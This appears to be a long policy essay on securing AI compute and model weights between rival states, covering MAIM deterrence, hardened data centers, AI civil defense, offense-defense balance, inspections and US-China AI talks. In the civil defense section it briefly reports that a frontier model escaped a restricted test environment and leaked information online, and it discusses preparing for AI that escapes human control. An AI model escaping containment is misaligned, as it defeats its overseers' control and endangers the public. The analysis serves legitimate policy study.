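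Hendrycks tries to meet this objection in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post introducing MAIM. He recommends putting "terrorist-proof" security ahead of security against superpowers, so that developers keep out gangs and terrorists but accept that a determined great power might get in. But other groups may learn of the weaknesses that let a state in. In 2017, a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency helped spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world. A state that stole a model might also sell it, publish it or guard it badly.

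The compromise would be hardest to maintain during an intelligence recursion. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says that developers should be able to stop both people and AI systems from stealing their critical software once AI could rapidly and autonomously improve to catastrophic capabilities. A careful developer would then have the strongest reason to tighten security, at the same time that rivals would most want to inspect its systems. A developer might tighten security in the same way whether it feared its own AI escaping or was about to make a bid for dominance.

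For now, rivals probably have less to fear from secrecy than this suggests. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, explains in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company cannot accept a measure that halves the speed of its research or drives its researchers to a competitor. Companies are adding protection gradually, and he does not expect it to stop sophisticated states from stealing the extremely powerful systems he thinks are coming soon. A later RAND report finds that algorithmic insights are harder to guard than weights because people can give them away in conversation or leave them on a screen. IAPS points out that nobody can memorize several terabytes of weights or read them out over the phone. So a rival that could no longer steal a model might still learn how its owner had trained it.

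American policy advice could still make Beijing expect to lose access to American models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* describes the American lead as narrow and singles out unreleased models, including those that power AI research, as attractive targets for Chinese theft and sabotage. A worried Chinese government would most want to see these models. The top priority of Gekker and colleagues could add to the worry, because it covers theft and sabotage with a single deterrence policy. If Washington threatened the same punishment for both, a rival would have less reason to choose theft, the milder act, over sabotage.

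### Is a sheltered copy like a second-strike force?

A sheltered copy of model weights, like a missile in a hardened silo, matters mainly after an attack, and an enemy that expects it to survive has less to gain from attacking. Copies spread over many secret sites also resemble missile submarines, because an attacker cannot be sure of finding them all.

But a surviving missile can punish the attacker, while a surviving copy only lets its owner go back to work. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about MAIM, sheltered copies reduce stability, whereas sheltered missiles increase it. MAIM works by interruption rather than retaliation, and a good backup shortens the interruption. Someone who doubts MAIM can conclude instead that copies make a crisis safer by making sabotage less tempting.

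A sheltered copy also depends on chips that remain exposed. A missile crew in a silo has everything it needs to launch, but the owner of sheltered weights still needs a working cluster to run them, and a rival can attack that too. This should make copies less alarming than bunkers, even to a government that takes MAIM seriously.

The comparison becomes closer if the owner shelters some chips along with the copy. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a modest underground site might keep a model skilled at cyberattacks running after the main clusters were destroyed. The owner could then use it against the attacker's power grid or data centers. Wildeford and Delaney think it unclear whether a state's ability to retaliate with AI would survive an enemy's first strike, and a site like this would be one way to ensure that it did. It could deter an attack much as a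 silo does. It could also launch unprovoked cyberattacks, and a few megawatts of computing in a tunnel would look much the same whichever use the owner intended.

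## Would civil defense against AI attacks look like preparation to use AI?

AI civil defense protects people and the services they depend on, rather than chips or model weights. It could still alarm a rival, as Soviet shelters alarmed some Americans, even though most of it also protects against criminals, accidents and ordinary epidemics.

### What AI civil defense would consist of

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) divides protective measures into those that make harm less likely or less severe, those that keep essential services running during an attack, those that restore normal service afterward, and those that make society less vulnerable to the next shock. Protecting one system may achieve little if another fails. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays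 kept airline employees from getting to work.

Defenses against cyberattacks include regular checks for software flaws, networks divided into sections so that an intruder in one cannot reach the rest, and offline backups that let a victim rebuild without paying a ransom. Operators of power grids and water plants also have to patch flawed software, which Hendrycks and colleagues note can take years or even decades. Some systems cannot stop running, some need old software to work with other equipment, and some of the original developers have gone out of business.

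AI can find software flaws much faster than people can, so some developers now practice differential access, which means giving a capable model to defenders before the public, or only to defenders. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners use its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was inviting about 150 more organizations. OpenAI runs a similar program called Trusted Access for Cyber.

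Protection against engineered disease starts with the companies that make DNA to order, which can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Detection networks can spot an outbreak early, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics can shorten it. Generous and colleagues raise the possibility of a nationwide system for producing countermeasures quickly, which they compare to traditional civil defense. They also want the United States to prepare for an AI system that escapes human control, with dedicated response teams, supplies already in place, and a machine for studying such systems that is cut off from outside networks.

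Bengio and colleagues found very little evidence about how well these measures work against AI-related harm. Known spending on them is also small compared with investment in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, was offering up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. A rival judging by budgets would see little sign that a country was preparing for an AI war.

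### How protection could free an attacker

Suppose states A and B can each use AI to black out the other's cities or shut down its hospitals. Neither does, because the other would retaliate in kind. If A alone becomes immune to such attacks, it can attack B without fearing that retaliation.

The danger depends on how much protection A has and who else has it. As an invented example, suppose A would gain 10 units from attacking B and lose 40 from B's reply, and good protection would reduce the damage from any AI-enabled attack by 80%.

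| | A's gain from attacking | Cost to A of B's reply | Result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state has protection | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| Only A has protection | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Both states have protection | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| Only A has protection, but there is a 1% chance of a nuclear reply that would cost A 1,000 | 10 | 18 | −8 |

Attacking is worthwhile only in the second row. B's fear is justified only if A's protection works, B lacks it, and B's ability to retaliate depends on the weaknesses A has fixed.

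Even without fear of retaliation, a government may also refrain from releasing a contagious virus because the virus would eventually reach its own people. It would lose that reason for restraint if it could detect and treat the disease at home. An air filter protects against nearly any airborne disease, so installing filters does not suggest a particular plan. Vaccinating soldiers against a virus never seen in nature would be much harder to explain.

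### Why the fear may be exaggerated

A would struggle to make itself immune. Suppose B knows 20 ways into A's power grid, and A finds and closes 16 of them. If each of the other four has a 50% chance of working, B still has a 94% chance that at least one will. A would have to close 19 to bring this down to 50%. The patching would still help A, because one successful break-in would do less damage than 20, but A's leaders could not count on escaping retaliation.

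Hendrycks and colleagues think AI often favors the attacker in biology and against critical infrastructure, because a virus copies itself while scientists are still working on a cure, and patches for infrastructure arrive late. If they are right, civil defense will probably not make anyone immune to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is similarly pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because the defenses would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. Such limits would leave people exposed to terrorists, but they should reassure a government worried that its rival will become invulnerable.

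B could also find other ways to retaliate. Generous and his coauthors suggest preparing a wide variety of weapons that an enemy could not defeat all at once, in case a breakthrough might otherwise prevent the United States from responding to an attack. They admit that this could invite a destabilizing arms race. So A's civil defense might make B build more weapons even if it never gave A the confidence to attack.

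If B had nuclear weapons, it would still have them after A had patched all its software. But B would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over an attack that closed a port for a week. If such an attack gained A only 1 unit, and B's reply would do 4 units of damage to A without protection but 0.8 with it, A might attack once it was protected. A nuclear power probably has less reason to fear conquest by a well-protected rival than more frequent harassment.

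Much of the protection would reach both countries anyway, because they run a lot of the same software. When someone fixes a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, Chinese operators can install the fix as easily as American ones. Vaccine recipes and air filter designs are easy to share, and a government that shares them gives up the advantage that would make its protection alarming. But a country with slow or poor operators may stay exposed after the fix is public, and a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was.

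Like hardening in a country under drone attack, civil defense is weak evidence of a government's motives, because every government has criminals, accidents and epidemics to worry about. Runaway AI gives peaceful states another reason to prepare. Generous and colleagues doubt that threats would work on such a system, since it would not share human incentives and might not respond to the prospect of punishment. If a country cannot deter such a system, it has to be able to withstand an attack.

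An aggressor might not need civil defense if its victim couldn't identify it. Generous and colleagues expect AI to help create weapons that are very hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and diseases that are slow to cause symptoms. These weapons could make civil defense look worse after an attack, since the victim might suspect whichever country had suffered least, even if that country just had better hospitals.

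### When building the defense builds the offense

A program that searches for software flaws usually has to show that they are real, often by breaking into a test copy of the software. Its owner then has a working method of attack until everyone installs the patch, and patching some industrial systems could take years. The owner can report the flaw to the software's developer or keep it for later use, and the search looks the same in both cases. Governments keep some flaws for spying, and the leaked American tool that helped spread WannaCry exploited one of them.

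AI tools do help defenders. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that searches for software flaws, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one in 2025. But giving powerful tools to hundreds of defenders also creates hundreds of places where thieves could look for them. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reported that at least one group had gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model through one of the company's vendors. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the model had also escaped a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet, the kind of incident that emergency planners worry about.

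Beijing could easily see Glasswing as more than a repair service, because an American company worked with the US government on a program that found thousands of serious flaws, some of them presumably in software that China uses. Few of the Chinese reactions available in English are about war. One, which ChinaTalk quoted under its headline, is a joke that "collecting protection money makes money too." BestHub's *Why Anthropic Is Hiding Claude Mythos and What It Means for China* presents a commentary that urges China to build its own Glasswing, with models that find flaws, reproduce them automatically and repair them. This is thin evidence, but it suggests envy and a wish to catch up more than fear of an American attack.

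Catching up could still start a spiral, even though each government could truthfully say it was defending its own networks. A Chinese system that reproduced flaws automatically would also be good at producing attacks, so American officials would have as much reason to worry about it as Chinese officials have to worry about Glasswing.

Some defensive work produces far fewer tools for attack. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funds a project called TRACTOR that aims to translate programs from C, a language that makes memory errors easy, into Rust, which prevents most of them. The translators can remove a whole class of flaws without learning how to exploit any of them. Dividing a network into sections or storing backups offline also doesn't help anyone break into someone else's computers.

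Biology has the same problem in a more dangerous form. To prepare a vaccine before an outbreak, researchers have to guess which viruses might cause one, and some have altered viruses in the laboratory to see what would make them spread more easily. Anyone who learns the answer could use it to start an epidemic, and an accident could also start one. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and warned that AI might increase that advantage.

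The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows work on dangerous agents for protective purposes, so whether an experiment is legal can depend on why someone is doing it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then hid a huge weapons program inside a supposedly civilian research organization. Foreign governments that remember this might distrust a secret laboratory that used AI to predict the next pandemic, even if it only made vaccines.

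### Can anyone separate defense from offense?

Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is the best-known advocate of favoring defensive technology. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), he argued that when defense is easier than attack, fewer people die and societies are freer. Switzerland could leave so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Better vaccines reduce the pressure to punish people who spread a disease, and safer software reduces the need to chase every hacker.

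Buterin called his philosophy d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In a restatement, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he imagined an outbreak in 2042 that ends within two months because buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus, and about 60% of people put on a mask or stay home when a device warns them, without anyone having to order it. He wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge." He also proposed making the owners of computers and laboratory equipment liable if an AI takes over their machines and causes a catastrophe, which would give thousands of private owners a reason to secure them.

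In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) admired the essay but doubted that anyone could sort technologies so neatly. He pointed out that many nuclear states describe their weapons as defensive. A government could even kill people by withholding a vaccine, though this would not make the vaccine an offensive weapon. He also worried about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that are simple to make and could destroy civilization. If any exist, he thinks the only sensible policy is probably to avoid discovering them, but a research program that looks for threats to defend against might discover one.

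Buterin had conceded that the categories would be imperfect, but he thought unclear cases were no reason to give up on the principle. He is probably right that an air filter is more defensive than a bomb. However, he judges a technology by whether it can hurt people, while a rival in a security dilemma also cares about what it would allow its owner to do. For example, he considers tools that let people live without long supply chains unlikely to help an attacker. A Cold War strategist might have replied that such tools could give a country less reason to avoid a nuclear war, because it could feed itself afterward.

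The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, which criticizes what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", imagines three countries. For each conflict, it divides the cost of attacking by the cost of defending, so a ratio above 1 favors the defender. Countryland would have to spend three times as much to attack Nationplace as Nationplace would to defend itself. But Nationplace could attack Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would need to defend itself. Multiplying 3 by one-sixth gives one-half, so the rivalry as a whole favors attack.

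Countryland then builds walls that raise the one-sixth to 1, and the product becomes 3. Both countries are now better off defending. But a third country, Stateground, has a secret stock of biological weapons that it never dared to use on Countryland because the disease would have spread back across the border. The walls make the first rivalry safer but the second much more dangerous, because they would keep the disease inside Countryland and so allow Stateground to attack.

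The example is contrived, but it is a good reason not to call any technology defensive without asking who the enemy is. The essay concludes that peace depends more on diplomacy than on invention. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that published estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation differ by a factor of a million, so governments could honestly disagree about whether a new tool had made attack or defense cheaper.

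Buterin's preference for decentralization answers part of this criticism. If instructions for a vaccine are public and any modern clinic can make it, B has the same protection as A, as in the third row of the table. Hendrycks and colleagues also want defensive technology to spread widely, but not technology that could help an attacker cause a catastrophe. Tools like Mythos can do both, so the case for restricting them to a few trusted defenders grows stronger as they become more powerful. *The dual-use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomes AI for defenders but objects that these restricted-access programs leave many people unprotected. A rival government would almost certainly be among them.

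Anthropic and its partners can still share the patches without sharing the model. This would protect Chinese hospitals as well as American ones and give Chinese officials less reason to fear American civil defense. But those officials would see only the flaws that Americans chose to report and would have to guess how many others the US government had withheld.

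## How could a state protect AI compute without alarming its rivals?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that rivals agree not to fortify their AI projects at all. Other options allow protection but try to make it less alarming. All of these approaches would require a state that only wants security to give up some safety, and an expansionist state could abuse any of them.

### A promise not to fortify

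Hendrycks and his coauthors model their proposal on the ABM Treaty, in which two rivals agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. Each government would promise to leave its frontier training clusters above ground and without heavy defenses. If both believed the promise, neither would start burying its clusters because of a rumor. Satellites would make compliance fairly easy to check.

But a deal between Washington and Beijing would not bind Iran, a terrorist group or others outside it, so the sites would remain exposed to them. After the drone strikes of 2026, few governments would leave a site worth billions of dollars undefended to calm a rival. The United States could accept the ABM Treaty more easily because in 1972 it faced hardly any long-range missiles except Soviet ones.

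Equal rules would also leave some states more vulnerable than others. Suppose state A has 20 large sites, state B has 4 of the same size, and each could destroy three of the other's in an attack. A would lose 15% of its compute and B would lose 75%. Even if B wanted only security, it might refuse to sign, or insist on protecting a larger share of its sites than A does.

An expansionist state could technically keep a mutual promise not to harden AI sites and still protect its compute in other ways. It could spread a training run over many ordinary buildings, fill warehouses with spare chips, or threaten war over any interference. It could then attack the site its rival had left exposed. A ban on dispersal would be hard to write, since companies already build in many places to find enough electricity.

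Hendrycks and his coauthors doubt that a bunker would fully protect a project. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach what was inside, and saboteurs could strike during construction. If so, a state gives up less by promising not to build one, but its rival also has less to fear if it does.

### Drone defenses but no deep burial

A narrower agreement would allow protection only against weak attackers. Governments could put up nets, jammers, short-range interceptors and walls that withstand a truck bomb, but could not put a frontier training cluster under hundreds of feet of rock. A great power could still hit the site with missiles, so it would keep the ability to interrupt a rival's training, which MAIM depends on. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to leave room for this, since they object to hardening "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation" rather than to all hardening.

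The agreement could use electricity to define which sites count. If it banned deep burial of any site above 100 megawatts, the small underground sites that Russian experts expect would fall well under the limit, but a buried version of Stargate UAE's first phase would exceed it. However, a state could dig ten 100-megawatt halls, link them with fiber and train across all of them, though more slowly than in one building. The ABM Treaty kept its two permitted areas far apart so that they could not combine, but distance is much less effective at preventing data centers from working together. A cap on each country's total buried capacity would work better than a limit on each site.

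Governments would probably want an exemption for sites that run hospitals, tax systems and other public services. An expansionist state could abuse this exemption more easily than any other part of the deal, because it could switch the same chips to AI research. A size limit would help, and an honest government would lose little by accepting one, because a payments system needs far less power than frontier training. Interceptors would need a limit too, since a defense built against drones could be expanded to stop missiles.

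A state that sought only security and worried mainly about terrorists could sign this agreement and still get most of the protection it wanted. The UAE would find it harder, because Iran fired missiles as well as drones at Gulf states. It might still stay within a cap by burying only its military data and spreading out the rest, which Emirati officials were already considering in September. A state that expected missiles from another great power would probably refuse, and its rivals could not tell from the refusal whether it was afraid or had hostile plans.

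### Telling rivals before building

A government could also tell its rivals about a hardened site before construction starts. The notice might give the site's location, size, power supply and purpose, and the kind of attack it is meant to survive. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, so that nobody would mistake a test for an attack. Iran's silence about Fordow and Russia's changing explanations for Yamantau instead made other countries more suspicious.

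Any state can claim a harmless purpose, so the claim should reassure a rival only to the extent that the rival could detect a lie. Suppose satellites, spies and defectors together had a 30% chance each year of exposing a false declaration. Over a three-year construction project, the chance of exposure would be about 66%. A rival that had found nothing wrong by then could worry somewhat less about the building. It would know much less about the software, which the owner could change the day after the last check.

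Announcing a site in advance reveals little if satellites would find it anyway, but the details can help an attacker. Knowing what a roof can withstand helps an attacker choose a weapon that would break it, and an early construction date gives saboteurs time to join the crew. A security-seeking state would probably disclose a site's size and purpose and keep its engineering secret, but an expansionist state would do the same and lie about the purpose.

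Gekker and colleagues, who want Washington to deter attacks on American AI, warn that publicly designating AI assets as strategic targets could tempt an adversary to act by advertising their value and vulnerability. They recommend a detailed and largely classified policy for officials, with a shorter, less specific public statement. Notices about data centers could likewise be detailed in private and brief in public. A private message to Beijing would not inform terrorists or Iran, although Beijing would still learn which sites to target. The wording could also help, since "We are protecting this site from drones" gives a rival less to worry about than "This site is vital to American leadership."

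### What a rival still cannot see

In a critique of MAIM published in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China can observe each other's AI progress well enough to know when to worry. Counting chips and data centers can miss an advance in method like DeepSeek's. Progress can also come in bursts, so a breakthrough might be over before a rival's analysts have understood it. By Arnold's count, they would have to watch at least a dozen American developers of frontier models and several more in allied countries, some of them working at several sites.

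Spying, the usual way of filling these gaps, can itself cause a crisis. A spy who can see how far a project has got can often steal its methods too, and the victim can't tell which the spy came for. Arnold also describes how uncertainty could push leaders to strike first, because each government might expect the other to attack if it thinks superintelligence is close.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race rather than on MAIM. That is a fair defense of their theory, but it doesn't help a government reassure a rival. A rival would learn little from seeing a data center's exposed roof if it couldn't also see the algorithms.

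Arnold thinks China can spy on American AI companies more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, because American companies have guarded their secrets poorly, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a state that watches people far more freely. Chinese developers publish many of their models, which offsets this advantage a little. If he is right, Washington would learn more than Beijing from inspections on equal terms, so Beijing would have less reason to agree to them.

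### The price of letting inspectors in

Inspections could reveal some things that satellites cannot, but the information that reassures a rival may also help it steal or attack. Katzke and Futerman take this trade-off between transparency and security from Coe and Vaynman. An ideal inspection would reveal only whether a state was keeping an agreement. An inspector who visited a training cluster to check that no intelligence recursion was underway might also see the training code, which could help a rival catch up, and the layout of the cooling system, which could help it plan an attack.

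Katzke and Futerman use Vaynman and Volpe's work to explain when the trade-off between inspection and secrecy is worst. If military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. If the technology is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, close inspection also reveals a lot of unrelated information. AI in general has both problems, so they think a treaty covering all of it would fail. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence alone, because developing it would take the very largest data centers and nobody depends on it until it exists. States could protect many of their secrets by keeping those training clusters separate from the chips that run AI for the military.

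This argument was more convincing when they wrote it in December 2024 than it is now. They acknowledged that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or get the same results with much less computing. A superintelligence project may also not be separate from ordinary business, because the companies most likely to attempt one sell their newest models to customers and may use the same clusters for both.

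A state should accept inspections if they reduce its expected loss from a race by more than the expected loss from inspectors stealing its secrets. Suppose a state would lose 100 units in a race, and estimates that inspections would cut the chance of one from 50% to 20%, which saves it 30 units on average. If there is a one-in-four chance that inspectors will steal secrets worth 40 units, the expected loss is 10 units, so the state should agree. But if the state leads in AI and its secrets are worth 150 units, the expected loss is 37.5 units, so it should refuse. The leading state, which rivals most want to inspect, therefore has the strongest reason to refuse inspections.

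Katzke and Futerman answer that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that states should tolerate a good deal of leakage. If the race in the example would cause a loss of 200 units, inspections would be worth 60, and even the leader would accept them. They also think trust could grow as each side watched the other comply, and that satellite checks on construction give away nothing an adversary doesn't already have. Along with inspectors, they suggest whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips. Whistleblowers would probably be a better check on the United States than on China.

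### Inspection that protects secrets

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI systems could inspect data centers, though they call the idea speculative. An AI inspector at the site would read the code and commands and tell the other government only whether the site was building a forbidden model. They compare the openness they want with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Hendrycks and Khoja later described early work on such tools as promising. Arnold objects that the tools do not exist yet and might arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

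A yes-or-no verdict can carry very little information. An inspector that answered once a minute for a year would send about 66 kilobytes, while the weights of a large model take up terabytes. That is too little to steal a model, but enough for a short description of how the owner trained it. The owner would therefore want verdicts only weekly or monthly.

False alarms could cause more trouble than leaks. If an inspection system checked 200 sites every month and wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time, there would be about 24 false alarms a year, and any of them could start a crisis. The two governments would need an agreed way to look into an alarm before anyone prepared an attack. They would also have to trust the inspection system, and each would suspect the other of hiding a back door in it.

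Monitoring chips remotely is another way to limit what outsiders learn. A chip could report its location, or record how much data it exchanges with other chips. Training needs far more of this traffic than running a finished model does, so the record could show whether a cluster was training a model or running one, without revealing anything about the model itself. The record would be less useful for identifying newer kinds of training in which a model spends much of its time attempting problems.

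A state that only wants security might accept monitors that its own engineers had taken apart and checked, while an expansionist state would try to tamper with them or smuggle unmonitored chips into a secret site. Monitors in American chips would also miss a growing share of Chinese computing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

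Hendrycks and his coauthors also mention joint off-switches, which would let states halt a project together without bombing it. An off-switch could in principle settle the argument about bunkers, because the owner could protect a cluster from drones, terrorists and missiles while a rival kept an agreed way to stop it. The difficulty is deciding who can use it. If either state could use it alone, an expansionist one could shut down its rival's most valuable industry whenever it liked. If both had to agree, the owner could refuse, leaving the rival without a way to stop the cluster short of attacking it.

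### Sharing protective methods

A state can also help its rival protect its own compute equally well. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for safer storage and transport of Russian nuclear warheads because it feared theft more than a well-guarded Russian arsenal. Governments could similarly share ways to protect data centers, such as keeping fire-suppression water off the servers, separating backups from the main network, and preventing criminals from stealing model weights. In the earlier game, this would spare a state the worst outcome, in which only its rival has protection.

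The effect of sharing protection methods depends on which ones states share. Someone who accepts MAIM would welcome sharing better fire systems but strongly oppose sharing plans for bunkers, since two governments with well-buried projects could race without either being able to stop the other. Someone who doubts MAIM might support sharing the bunker plans too, because neither side would gain much by attacking first. A state that explains how its defenses work also shows others how to get around them, so a state seeking only security could safely share its backup procedures but not the software that guides its interceptors. An expansionist state could also accept the help and use it to protect an undeclared project.

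### Hardening, hiding and threatening retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney's strategy of hardening, concealment and massive retaliation puts much less weight on reassuring rivals. The strategy does not depend on a rival's honesty, so cheating would not defeat it. It might also discourage attackers that would never sign an agreement.

Gekker and colleagues support part of it. Private companies own most of the frontier AI systems in the United States, and Washington has not said how it would respond if a government attacked or stole from them, so an adversary might decide that the consequences would be acceptable. They want Washington to commit credibly to proportionate penalties, such as economic sanctions. They do not recommend concealment.

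Concealment would probably alarm rivals more than anything else in the strategy, and it might not work. The owner of a large project could hide a site's purpose but not its existence, so rivals would see an unexplained bunker. Hendrycks and Khoja predict that an opaque, heavily hardened race would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation.

The threat of massive retaliation has its own risks. Gekker and colleagues note that Washington usually works out who was behind a major cyberattack but has more trouble proving it in public. Training runs also fail by accident. A president who had promised massive retaliation might have to choose between looking weak and going to war over what could be an equipment failure, such as a faulty cooling pump.

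A government could warn that any attack on its data centers would have serious consequences and still tell its rivals how large the sites are and what they do. Such openness would suit a state that wants only security better than secrecy would. But it would not reassure a rival that was sure the sites would produce a superintelligence, because that rival objects to the project itself.

### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

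The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials valued such talks for what they could reveal about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who read this had good reason to say as little as possible in the talks.

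In September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Beijing calls the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue, and the White House prefers "Super Intelligence Dialogue." Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November.

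Much about the channel is still undecided. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that it might cover incidents such as an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thought how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, which is the same trade-off between transparency and security.

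According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the expected agenda for November included hacking, biological weapons, AI agents that escape control, military uses and mass surveillance. Bessent also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If he is right, a formal ban on fortifying data centers is out of reach for now, and advance notice or shared methods are more realistic.

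Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent abroad.

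On November 20 Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said he would bar American companies from building data centers abroad. If he enforces this, the largest American clusters will be far from the wars that make heavy protection easy to explain.

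By early December it was unclear from public reports whether the dialogue had held its own November session. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time that year. Their armed forces were still working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), and progress had been slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

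Data center protection has not turned up in published accounts of these meetings, but the accounts are thin, and officials could have raised it in private. The incident channel would be a natural place to start discussing protection, since a government could use it to announce a new bunker or to ask whether a sudden failure at a training cluster was sabotage.
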